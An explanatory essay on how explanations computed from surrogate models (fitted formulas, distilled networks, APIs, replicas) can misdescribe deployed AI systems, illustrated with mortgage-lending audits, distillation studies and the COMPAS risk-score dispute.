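# When explanations computed on a surrogate model misdescribe the deployed system

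## What counts as a surrogate, and what is inferred from it

People who want to know how an AI system behaves often examine a substitute. They fit a simple formula to its answers, inspect the internals of a smaller model, or query a developer interface when the public uses an app. The substitute is called a *surrogate*, and the system whose outputs reach users is the *deployed system*. Engineers similarly use fast approximations in place of slow simulations. In AI, surrogates are used in audits, safety testing and interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network computes internally.

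Suppose a mortgage lender decides applications with a secret model. An auditor obtains 10,000 past applications with the lender's decisions and fits a short formula to them, using only income and debt. The formula reproduces 94% of the decisions and gives debt more weight than income. A newspaper then reports that debt is the most important factor in the lender's algorithm. The auditor never saw that algorithm, so the evidence for the report is the weight of debt in the auditor's formula.

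A real investigation worked in much the same way. In August 2021 The Markup, an American news site, published "Denied: The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms". *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes the method, a logistic regression (a formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into the probability of a yes or no) with 17 variables, fitted to about 2.4 million applications from 2019. In the fitted model, a Black applicant's odds of denial were 1.8 times a white applicant's when the other variables were held fixed. The algorithms in the headline were mainly underwriting programs that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that buy home loans, create or require. An accompanying newsletter, *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), explained that the public data did not include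 those programs' recommendations, so the reporters had only the lenders' final decisions, which come after the algorithm has run.

### The deployed system, layer by layer

The deployed system is everything that produces what users receive, and the trained model is only one part of it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers and regulatory documents and proposes defining the model narrowly, as the trained parameters and the architecture that uses them. It defines a system as the model plus an interface, the configuration and any further components.

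The core of the deployed system is its weights, the numbers learned in training. Chips and number formats carry out the arithmetic, and a difference in rounding can change the model's choice between two words that are nearly tied. Settings such as temperature control how much chance enters each choice. The system prompt contains instructions that the operator places before the conversation and the user does not see. Filters screen inputs and outputs. Tools let the model search the web or run code, and memory is whatever the product keeps from earlier turns. Routing sends a request to one of several models. The version is the state of all these parts when the user asked.

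Changes to the outer layers can substantially alter a product even when the model's weights stay the same. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. A new line in the system prompt also limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, as part of a set of prompt changes that hurt coding quality. None of these changes affected the API, through which other programs query the same models.

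In mortgage lending, an underwriting program issues a recommendation, and the lender may then apply stricter rules of its own. The applicant receives the combined result.

### Five kinds of surrogate

The auditor's formula is a simple model fitted to the answers of the *target*, meaning whatever the final claim is about. People usually build such a surrogate because the target is secret. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained a readable model to imitate the risk ratings published by Lending Club, an online lender, without knowing what type of model the lender used or which inputs went into it. Their model missed the ratings by about 2.6 points on a scale from 2 to 36. People also often build surrogates because the target takes a lot of computation to run, especially when it is a physical simulation. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*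 (2026) warns engineers that an explanation computed on a surrogate describes the surrogate, and has meaning only where the surrogate is accurate.

A surrogate can also be a different model, whether a distilled one (a network trained to imitate a larger network's outputs), a smaller one from the same family, or an unrelated one. It is often as hard to interpret as the target. But anyone can download an open model's weights, look at its internal states and alter them, none of which is possible with a closed model. A surrogate may also be much cheaper to run, and a tester can rehearse an attack on it without touching a product that people are using.

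Interpretability researchers need surrogates even when they have full access to a network, because it can have billions of weights, too many for a person to make sense of directly. They therefore build simplified copies of the network's internals. In a *replacement model*, they swap some parts of the network for simpler trained parts that people can read. In circuit analysis, they identify a small subnetwork and attribute a behaviour to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating all such explanations as surrogate models, meaning simpler descriptions built to answer chosen questions about a larger system.

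A surrogate can also be the same product reached through another access point, or another version of it. Auditors like the API because a script can send it thousands of identical questions cheaply and under fixed settings, which is awkward in a chat window. But *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared the two routes for seven systems on nine benchmarks and found that every system had higher average accuracy through the API. Results can also change between versions. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim, and the score for Grok's web version settled at 71 after an unannounced patch, then later dropped to nearly zero on a newer model.

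The closest surrogate is a *replica*, a copy meant to be the same system, such as the same weights on another machine or a restored snapshot. A *replay* reruns a recorded episode from a chosen point, with or without a change. Investigators want replicas because they can repeat a failure on one as often as they like without harming anyone. It is hard to know in advance how exact the copy has to be. Neither daily use by Anthropic's staff nor the company's tests at first reproduced a set of faults in Claude Code, and some of the staff were using a version meant for testing new features instead of the exact public build. Even tests on builds meant for outside users missed one of the faults, a memory bug, because an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

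### Attribution, intervention and counterfactual

Most claims drawn from surrogates are about causes, and three ideas cover the basic vocabulary. The auditor's formula is enough to show all of them. Say it reads:

score = 20 + 0.5 × income − debt ratio

Income is in thousands of dollars, the debt ratio is monthly debt payments as a percentage of monthly income, and a score of 10 or more means approval. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt ratio of 45 scores 20 + 30 − 45 = 5 and is denied.

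An *attribution* is a number for how much one part of the input changed the output relative to a comparison case. The average applicant in the records has an income of 80 and a debt ratio of 30, and so a score of 30. The denied applicant scores 25 points lower, with income accounting for 10 of those points (0.5 × 20) and debt for 15. Another applicant, who was only just approved, has the same income as the denied applicant, 60, but a debt ratio of 40. The denied applicant scores 5 points lower than this one, and debt accounts for the whole gap. Both sets of attributions are correct for their own comparison. When a model is too complicated to calculate attributions this way, methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate them.

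An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one thing while everything else is held fixed. For example, the auditor sets the debt ratio to 35 and leaves income alone, and the score rises to 15, which is an approval. Researchers also intervene inside networks by setting one internal value to a chosen number and observing the output.

A *counterfactual* is a statement about how a particular past case would have turned out if something had been different. For example, if this applicant's debt ratio had been 40 or less, the answer would have been yes. When the system is a fixed formula and every input is on record, an intervention is enough to show whether the counterfactual is true.

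The auditor can do none of this on the lender's own model. The auditor has only records, and comparing two recorded applicants with different debts is not an intervention, because people with more debt tend to differ in other ways too, such as in credit history. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that when inputs are correlated like this, the coefficients of even a plain linear model no longer adequately describe what each input contributes. Tan and colleagues designed their method for an auditor in this position, who has recorded scores and outcomes but cannot submit a new applicant.

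### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is about what the system outputs. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, report that lenders denied about 18% of Black mortgage applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Anyone with complete records can establish this by counting.

A stronger claim says which inputs drive the output. Martinez's regression was an attempt at one, and the lending industry objected that it lacked credit scores, which the government strips from the public data. The Markup answered that the federal consumer finance agency, which does hold the scores, had found higher denial rates for people of color even at equal scores. Bhutta and colleagues worked with the confidential data. After they controlled for credit score, debt, loan size relative to the property's value and the underwriting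 program's own recommendation, the gap between Black and white applicants was 2 percentage points, with gaps of about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. (An odds ratio of 1.8 and a gap of 2 points are different measures, so the two results do not line up directly.)

A claim about mechanism, meaning which part of the system produces the result and how, is stronger still. The 2021 headline implied such a claim by using the word "algorithms". Bhutta and colleagues could see the programs' recommendations, which the reporters could not, so they were able to separate the program from the lender. The programs are not allowed to use race, or proxies for it such as neighbourhood, but they recommended approval less often for Black and Hispanic applicants, who had lower credit scores and more debt on average. Lenders did not always follow the recommendations. To explain the leftover gap, the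 economists rated each lender's strictness by how readily it denied white applicants with given finances. Strict lenders had larger leftover gaps, and the most lenient had gaps close to zero. The economists concluded that risk factors missing even from the confidential data, such as an applicant's cash reserves, explain at least some of the leftover gap.

Researchers can also infer a mechanism from the fine detail of a surrogate. In the model that Tan and colleagues fitted to Lending Club's ratings, having a mortgage raised the risk more in 2007 and 2008 than in later years, but the change was much smaller than in a second model they had trained on actual defaults. They suggested that Lending Club might update its scoring slowly. This was a guess about the company's practice based on the shape of a curve in a surrogate, and they cautioned that such differences have several possible explanations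 and that only further testing can show which is right.

The strongest claim assigns blame, which requires a mechanism, a standard of conduct and someone bound by that standard. Bhutta and colleagues defined discrimination as treating applicants with the same observed risk differently. They did not count neutral rules that disadvantage one group more, and they noted that the differences in risk may come from earlier discrimination. A reader with a broader standard could accept every number in their study and still blame the lenders or the rules. Courts also have to assign fault among the layers of an AI system. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the parts they had built around the model had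 elicited the output.

### The inference and its hidden premise

Whatever the surrogate and whatever the claim, the reasoning has one form:

1. The surrogate has property P.
2. The surrogate resembles the target in respect R.
3. So the target has property P.

In the lender's case, P is "debt outweighs income" and R is agreement on 94 of 100 past decisions. P and R are different for the other kinds of surrogate.

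| Surrogate | R, the resemblance people cite | P, the property they carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model fitted to answers | It reproduces most of the decisions | Debt outweighs income |
| Open model in place of a closed one | Similar design, similar test scores | A certain phrase sets off a refusal |
| Replacement model | It gives the same next word | A certain chain of internal steps yields the answer |
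| Developer interface | The same model name | The rate of harmful answers |
| Restored snapshot | The same weights and conversation | Deleting one message prevents the failure |

The conclusion does not follow without another premise, which people seldom state. The premise is that if systems like these resemble each other in R, and P holds for one, then P holds for the other. Sometimes this is close to trivial. If two systems give the same answer to every possible input, any claim about one system's answers is also true of the other's. The premise is harder to justify in the lender's case, because R concerns decisions and P concerns what drives them. If credit-card balances rise and fall with the debt ratio in the auditor's records, a formula built on balances might match just as many decisions, and the newspaper's headline would have been different. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through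 the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes this as the Rashomon effect, in which many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features.

R can also be vague, because "agrees with the target" doesn't specify which inputs were checked. In one experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a simple model built to explain a single decision agreed with its target better at some distance from that decision than close to it. Most of the test points lay at a distance, so the average score overstated how well the model agreed with its target near the decision. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state, before they call a surrogate good, which questions it is meant to answer, what forms it may take, and how they will measure its errors. The auditor's 94% measures how well the formula matches the lender's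 decisions about past applicants. The newspaper's claim depends on what the lender would have decided had those applicants' debts been different, and nobody has tested the formula on that question.

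## Agreement in predictions and agreement in reasons

The auditor's 94% measures *prediction fidelity*, which is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the target's on the same inputs. The newspaper's headline also depended on *faithfulness*, which means that an explanation describes what the target computes. People often take a high fidelity score as evidence of faithfulness, partly because fidelity is much easier to measure.

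In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a tool that explains a language model's answers by highlighting words in the text. The tool highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would get better at spotting wrong answers, yet the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings.

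They also found that researchers who test faithfulness by measuring fidelity assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Two models that reason identically will make the same predictions, so any disagreement proves that the surrogate's reasoning differs from the target's somewhere. But the newspaper relied on the converse, that the same predictions imply the same reasoning, and a small example is enough to refute that.

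### A surrogate that agrees on 900 people in 1,000

Suppose a system screens 1,000 people, and most of the young ones happen to belong to a group called B.

| | In group B | Not in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 450 | 50 |
| 25 or older | 50 | 450 |

The system uses only age and flags everyone under 25. An auditor who suspects discrimination tries group membership first and stops at a surrogate that flags everyone in group B. Both rules flag the 450 people under 25 in B and pass the 450 older people outside it, so they agree on 900 of the 1,000 people, or 90%.

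If each person's group changes but their age stays the same, the system's answer changes for nobody and the surrogate's changes for all 1,000. If each person's age crosses 25 but their group stays the same, the system's answer changes for all 1,000 and the surrogate's changes for nobody.

The 100 disagreements show which of the two rules the system follows. The system flags all 50 young people outside B and none of the 50 older people in B, so its answers follow age rather than group. The two rules give the same answers for the other 900 people, because the young people among them are all in B and the older people are all outside it. An auditor who dismisses the 100 cases as a tolerable error rate discards the only evidence in the records that distinguishes the two rules.

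Sometimes the records contain no cases where the surrogate and the system disagree. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still use the wrong input. In their construction, two inputs are always equal. The system checks whether one is at least zero and the surrogate checks the other, so their predictions match on every real case.

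They then tried something similar with data on about 32,000 American defendants released on bail. They built a risk model that used race and gender, and fitted surrogates to it that could use neither. Two of these surrogates still matched 97.3% and 98.2% of the model's predictions. They showed 41 law students either the model itself or one surrogate, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model said yes, compared with 70% and 88% of those who saw these two surrogates. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is very large.

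Testing on a new sample of people may not expose a surrogate like this. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that surrogates built to look fairer than their target model can keep their high fidelity on people outside the group they were built for.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions should not rest on surrogate explanations at all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019, gives an argument with three premises:

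1. An explanation that was completely faithful to a model would equal the model, and nobody would then need the original. So every explanation is wrong somewhere.
2. A surrogate that matches the model on 90 cases in 100 gets the other ten wrong. With one explanation in ten mistaken, nobody can rely on any of them, or on the model behind them.
3. Even a surrogate with almost identical predictions may use completely different features.

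The claim that every explanation is wrong somewhere confuses omission with error. "Changing a person's group never changes the system's answer" is true of the system in the example, though it leaves out age. "The system flags 90% of group B and 10% of everyone else" is also true, and it is useful to anyone who cares who gets flagged. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation is an approximation and must fail on some inputs. They conclude that researchers should grade faithfulness by stating the models, tasks or kinds of input for which an explanation is good enough to use.

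This reply holds only for statements that keep to a stated scope. A surrogate that returns an answer for every input amounts to a claim about every input, and Rudin is right that some of those claims will be false. Her suggestion to call most of these products "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations" fits this point well.

The 90% agreement figure is correct for predictions, but it doesn't measure agreement in reasons. The group-B surrogate gets the results wrong for 100 people and the reason wrong for all 1,000. Suppose that 100 of the young people are 23 or 24, and that another surrogate flags everyone under 23. It also agrees with the system on 900 people, but it correctly uses age and only sets the cutoff two years too low. The same score can therefore accompany a completely wrong explanation or a nearly right one. A bad explanation also doesn't settle whether to trust the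 model, which may have a good record that anyone can check against outcomes.

The premise that a surrogate may use different features from the model it explains is correct, and it is the strongest objection to surrogate explanations. The group-B surrogate and the bail surrogates both do this, and Rudin's own example is COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. The premise doesn't show that any particular surrogate uses different features, but it does mean that anyone who presents a surrogate as an explanation needs evidence beyond a fidelity score.

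Rudin proposes using models simple enough for people to read, which then serve as their own explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs testing. For example, researchers used to regard attention weights, which control how much a network draws on each word, as built-in explanations, but later work cast doubt on that. Rudin's remedy also works only for people who can choose the model. An auditor examining a lender's secret system must still find a way to test the surrogate's reasons.

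### Testing on altered inputs

Some attribution methods use the slope of a model's output, meaning how fast the output changes as one input moves. Close agreement in outputs guarantees nothing about slopes. Take any smooth function of x and add the term e·sin(x/e²), where e is a small positive number. A sine stays between −1 and 1, so the output moves by at most e. The slope of the added term is

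e × (1/e²) × cos(x/e²) = (1/e) × cos(x/e²)

which reaches 1/e. With e = 0.01, the two functions never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes differ by up to 100. A smaller e brings the outputs closer together and lets the slopes differ even more. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a more general result: for any classifier there is another that behaves the same on the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps, the pictures that mark which parts of an input mattered.

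Attributions that compare two actual outputs are better behaved. Let f be the target and g the surrogate, and let x be the original input and x′ the altered one. The gap between their attributions is

[f(x) − f(x′)] − [g(x) − g(x′)] = [f(x) − g(x)] − [f(x′) − g(x′)]

If the models differ by at most e on both x and x′, each bracket on the right is at most e in size, so the attributions differ by at most 2e. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) extends this bound to a family of methods, including the Shapley values behind SHAP, that remove features and fill in substitute values. For a model with d features, the distance between the two lists of attributions is at most 2√d times the largest gap between the models.

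The guarantee also requires a small gap on the altered input, which an ordinary fidelity score does not measure. If we switch everyone's group in the example of 1,000 people, the two rules agree on only 100 of them, so a surrogate with 90% fidelity on the original inputs has 10% fidelity on the altered ones.

Lin and colleagues also calculate how far apart two models' average outputs can be after features are removed, when only some of the altered inputs are realistic. Suppose the models differ by at most e on realistic inputs, a fraction Q of the altered inputs are realistic, and no output exceeds B in absolute value. The gap between the average outputs can then be as large as e·Q + 2B(1 − Q). With e = 0.01, Q = 0.9 and B = 1, that is 0.209, about twenty times the largest gap on realistic inputs.

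An explanation method can avoid this problem by filling in only values that are realistic given the rest of the input. Two models that agree on realistic data then get the same attributions. But in Lakkaraju and Bastani's construction, two inputs are always equal and each rule uses only one of them. Shapley values computed this way give each input half the credit under both rules. The attributions match because they no longer show which input a rule uses.

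A fidelity score must therefore be reported with the inputs used to compute it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* includes these inputs in its definition, which averages the squared gap between the surrogate's and the target's probabilities over a stated distribution of inputs. This distribution can differ from the one used to fit the surrogate. Computing the score requires the target's outputs but no access to its internals, so an auditor who can submit invented cases can score a surrogate on exactly the input changes that a claim is about.

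The auditor can also compare reasons directly. DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes two checks: whether the same features rank highest for both models, and whether similar changes to an input flip both answers. The result will depend on what the auditor changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) found that some tests of faithfulness change the features an explanation names, while others change all the rest. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often give the same answer for different reasons.

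### Why many models fit equally well

Because of the Rashomon effect, there are usually many surrogates with the wrong reasons, so ending up with one doesn't require bad luck or bad faith. A *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose performance on a task is within a small tolerance of the best. *VAR* (2025) traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, and notes that noise in the data makes these sets large and that several models will look equally good on any finite dataset.

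*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. One of its examples is a standard epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Data from the first weeks reveal only that difference. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day. But the model predicts that the outbreak will peak with about 30% of the population infected at once in the first case, and under 5% in the second.

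They found the same thing in large networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. All scored close to 75.9% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, yet any two of them disagreed, on average, on 16% of the images. They disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings, but they classified only about 26% of those images correctly, which leaves a lot of room to disagree.

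Their language experiment bears more directly on reasons. They produced 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. They then measured whether each version treated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these leanings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. Someone who studied one version to learn how much another relied on gender could be badly wrong, even though both came from the same procedure.

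This gives whoever reports the results some control over the explanation. If near-optimal models rank the features differently, a person can pick the model whose explanation they prefer without losing any performance, a problem *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls "explanation hackability". The choice of model can also affect the explanation without anyone intending it. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats as already established that equally accurate models of gene activity point to different genes.

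These results concern models that predict real outcomes equally well. A surrogate has to match a target's outputs instead, but the same reasoning applies with those outputs in place of the correct answers. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that models with similar predictions on one range of inputs can diverge on another. The epidemiologist has to wait for the outbreak to continue, but if the deployed system accepts new queries, an auditor can test it on inputs where the candidate surrogates diverge and discard those that don't match its outputs.

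### How closely students match their teachers

Distillation ought to be the best case for a surrogate, since the distilled network (the student) is trained only to imitate the larger one (the teacher). *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often the student's top answer matched the teacher's on new images. Agreement passed 99% for a small network that read handwritten digits. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the best student trained to imitate a team of five networks agreed with the team about 86% of the time. In another test, the student had the same architecture as its teacher and could in principle have copied it exactly, but agreed only about 77% of the time.

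Stanton and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch between student and teacher to optimization, the process that adjusts a network's weights. One student disagreed with its teacher on about 17% of its training images even after 5,000 passes through them. When they started a student's weights three-eighths of the way from random values to the teacher's, agreement rose to nearly 100%, which shows that a matching student existed but ordinary training had failed to find it.

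They also showed that agreement can arise without copying. If one model is right 95% of the time and another 75%, the two must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if neither was trained on the other. To account for this, they trained students on a different teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher almost as well as its own students did, which suggests that much of the measured agreement came from both networks being right.

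Later work supports and extends the main finding. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students that gain more from distillation also match their teachers more closely, though never completely. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tested 30 student–teacher pairs on particle physics data. In every pair, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared successes, so distillation does transfer something specific to the teacher.

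In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled language models into students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation raised the average performance of the smallest students by up to 10%. But on mathematical problems they found no significant link between a student's performance and how often it agreed with its teacher, and good students did not always reproduce the teacher's reasoning steps. They measured the match in reasoning by overlap in wording. Low overlap is weak evidence that the underlying computation differs, because two correct solutions can be worded quite differently.

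Lin and colleagues expect attributions to survive "accurate model distillation", which follows mathematically if "accurate" means a small gap between student and teacher on every input that the attribution method uses. A student that picks a different label from its teacher for 14% or 23% of ordinary photographs doesn't meet that condition. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student's retained test score should not be the default evidence that distillation worked. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) uses a more direct check, correlating how much each part of an image contributed to the student's answer with how much it contributed to the teacher's.

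### Fidelity to a model and fidelity to the world

A surrogate that passed all these tests would still only describe its target model. If the lender's model weighs debt heavily, a faithful surrogate will show that, but it won't show whether the lender is right that debt makes people default.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured the difference on medical insurance cost data using R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a model's predictions account for. A neural network reached 0.87 on the real costs, and a linear model fitted to the same costs reached 0.78. A second linear model, fitted to the network's predictions, reached 0.92 on those predictions but only 0.67 on the real costs. A person who wanted a simple account of what drives insurance costs would have done better to fit a linear model directly to the costs than to the network's predictions.

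The drop seems a little too large. If both linear models were the best possible fits to the same people, adding a linear correction to the network would raise its R² from 0.87 to about 0.98, and training is very unlikely to have missed such an easy improvement. Some of the drop probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models. Some drop is still expected, because the surrogate was never fitted to the real costs.

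Fidelity can also stay level while a model's accuracy changes. In a second test, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, leaving out the areas with the lowest and highest incomes, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 on both the middle and highest incomes. The network predicted prices much better than the surrogate on middle incomes, but its errors grew so much on the highest incomes that the surrogate was more accurate there.

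## A disputed case: race and the COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is a set of scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. American courts use them in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, and jails use them too, as *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* describes. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, which became part of equivant in 2017, kept the formula secret. Journalists and academics who wanted to know whether the scores were biased against Black defendants therefore fitted their own models to the scores. They used records from the same county but reached opposite conclusions.

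### ProPublica's two findings

The dispute began in May 2016 with an article by ProPublica, an American news organisation. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes its method. The reporters used a public records request to get two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and kept only the defendants whom the county had scored before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10. COMPAS labels 1 to 4 "low", and the reporters counted 5 and above as higher risk. They searched court records for new offences in the two years after scoring.

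| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but scored higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but scored low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Scored higher risk, and did reoffend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

These counts use real scores and records rather than a surrogate model, but they depend on definitions. ProPublica treated a new arrest as a new offence, and Northpointe objected that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores. ProPublica replied that the gap is wider when only high scores are counted, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk.

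The other finding came from a logistic regression that ProPublica fitted to the scores of 6,172 defendants. The regression used race, sex, number of prior offences, type of charge, whether the person later reoffended, and three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45) to predict whether a person got a higher-risk score. Being Black had a coefficient of 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher-risk score by about 1.6. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants who were otherwise the same on these variables.

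The 45% holds for one kind of defendant. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and doesn't reoffend, the model gives a 17.9% chance of a higher-risk score. For a Black man with the same record, it gives 25.9%, which is 45% higher. If both men are under 25, the chances are 44.6% and 56.4%, an increase of about 26%.

ProPublica's regression was not a copy of COMPAS, because it included race and later offences. ProPublica reported that race is not one of the 137 questions behind the scores, and no score can use an offence that hasn't happened yet. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says the aim was to find out whether race and high scores are associated after controlling for other factors, and concludes that those factors cannot explain the racial gap in scores. But that conclusion requires three age bands and a count of prior offences to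 capture everything COMPAS takes from a person's age and record. Anything they miss can end up in the race coefficient. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) makes a related objection, that other models might explain the scores equally well without race. Its experiment doesn't provide such a model, because the models in it predict new offences instead of COMPAS scores.

### Reading the age effect off the lowest scores

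Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that ProPublica had got the effect of age wrong, and they tried to recover the real one. They started from a formula for the violent-crime score in Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which leaves out the values of the weights:

violent score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

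The last three terms are subscales, each built from several questionnaire answers. Only the two age terms lower the score. So the lowest possible score at age 40, for example, should belong to someone first arrested at 40 who has the minimum on every subscale. If the data contain such a person at most ages, these people will form the lower edge of a plot of score against age, and under the printed formula that edge would be a straight line.

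The edge they found was curved. They described it with a linear spline (straight segments joined end to end), fitted to 100 people for the general score. COMPAS computes raw scores and then converts them to a scale of 1 to 10. The raw general score falls by 0.056 per year of age up to 33, by 0.033 per year from there to about 50, and by 0.021 per year after that. The raw violent score falls much faster among the very young, by 0.205 per year until about 22, and by 0.026 per year after 48.

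This matters for race because Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants. On the spline, the general score differs by 0.34 points between those two ages, but ProPublica's regression treats them as equal because both fall in its middle age band. If Black defendants are also younger within that band, its estimate of the effect of race will include some of the effect of age.

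Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the spline from each person's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race as an input. With boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, the typical error on the general score was 0.506 with race and 0.521 without. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. They also repeated ProPublica's regression and found a large race coefficient, but argued that an accurate model that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS uses it.

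That last argument is right, for the same reason that the rule based on group B could match a system that used only age. But the numbers are weaker evidence of a "weak" dependence than they seem. Race reduced the error in all eight reported comparisons (four methods on each of two scores), and a small change in error can accompany a fair-sized gap between groups. If two groups of equal size have remainders that differ on average by d, in a way that the other inputs cannot predict, then leaving race out of the model raises the squared error by d²/4. Here the difference in squared error is 0.521² − 0.506² = 0.0154, so d is about 0.25. On the spline, that is the effect of more than four years of age on a defendant in their twenties.

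A gap of that size wouldn't show that COMPAS uses race or a stand-in for it, because the remainder also contains the effect of every question whose answers the researchers didn't have. For the general score, those questions included all 12 items on work and education and all ten on drug use. Rudin and colleagues expected these subscales to be highly correlated with race.

### What the reconstruction assumes

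For most ages, the method needs at least one person with the minimum score on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could check this fully for criminal involvement, where they had all four items, but only partly for violence (eight of nine) and noncompliance (three of five), and not at all for the other two subscales. They also assumed that each input contributes separately to the score, that only the age terms can lower it, and that the lowest score at each age belongs to people with no points on any subscale.

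The unchecked subscales could produce the curve even if the formula is linear. Suppose nearly all defendants in their late teens get some points for vocation and education, because few have finished school or found steady work. The lower edge would then rise at the youngest ages, and a linear formula would look steeper there, as in the reported curve.

The spline also mixes the effects of current age and age at first arrest. Everyone exactly on the edge was first arrested at their current age, so the edge reflects both age terms together, but Rudin and colleagues attribute all of it to current age. For a 40-year-old first arrested at 18, subtracting the spline removes the amount for someone first arrested at 40. Whatever the formula adds for the earlier arrest stays in the remainder, where they looked for an effect of race. Their prediction models included both ages, which could correct for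 some of this.

Rudin and colleagues write that only the designers of COMPAS know the true formula, "so our hypotheses cannot be verified." They still prefer their method to fitting a model to all the scores at once. Tan and colleagues, who studied Lending Club's ratings, had also fitted a readable model to COMPAS, and Rudin and colleagues object that such a model will use age to make up for missing survey answers that are correlated with age. The lower edge avoids this problem if the assumptions hold, because the people on it have no points from the missing answers.

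### How much could race matter?

A researcher can ask what all the good surrogates have in common instead of choosing one. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) start with a measure they call model reliance. They measure a model's squared error, shuffle one set of inputs among the people in the data so that those inputs carry no information, and measure the error again. Reliance is the second error divided by the first, so a value of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference and a value of 2 means that it doubles the error.

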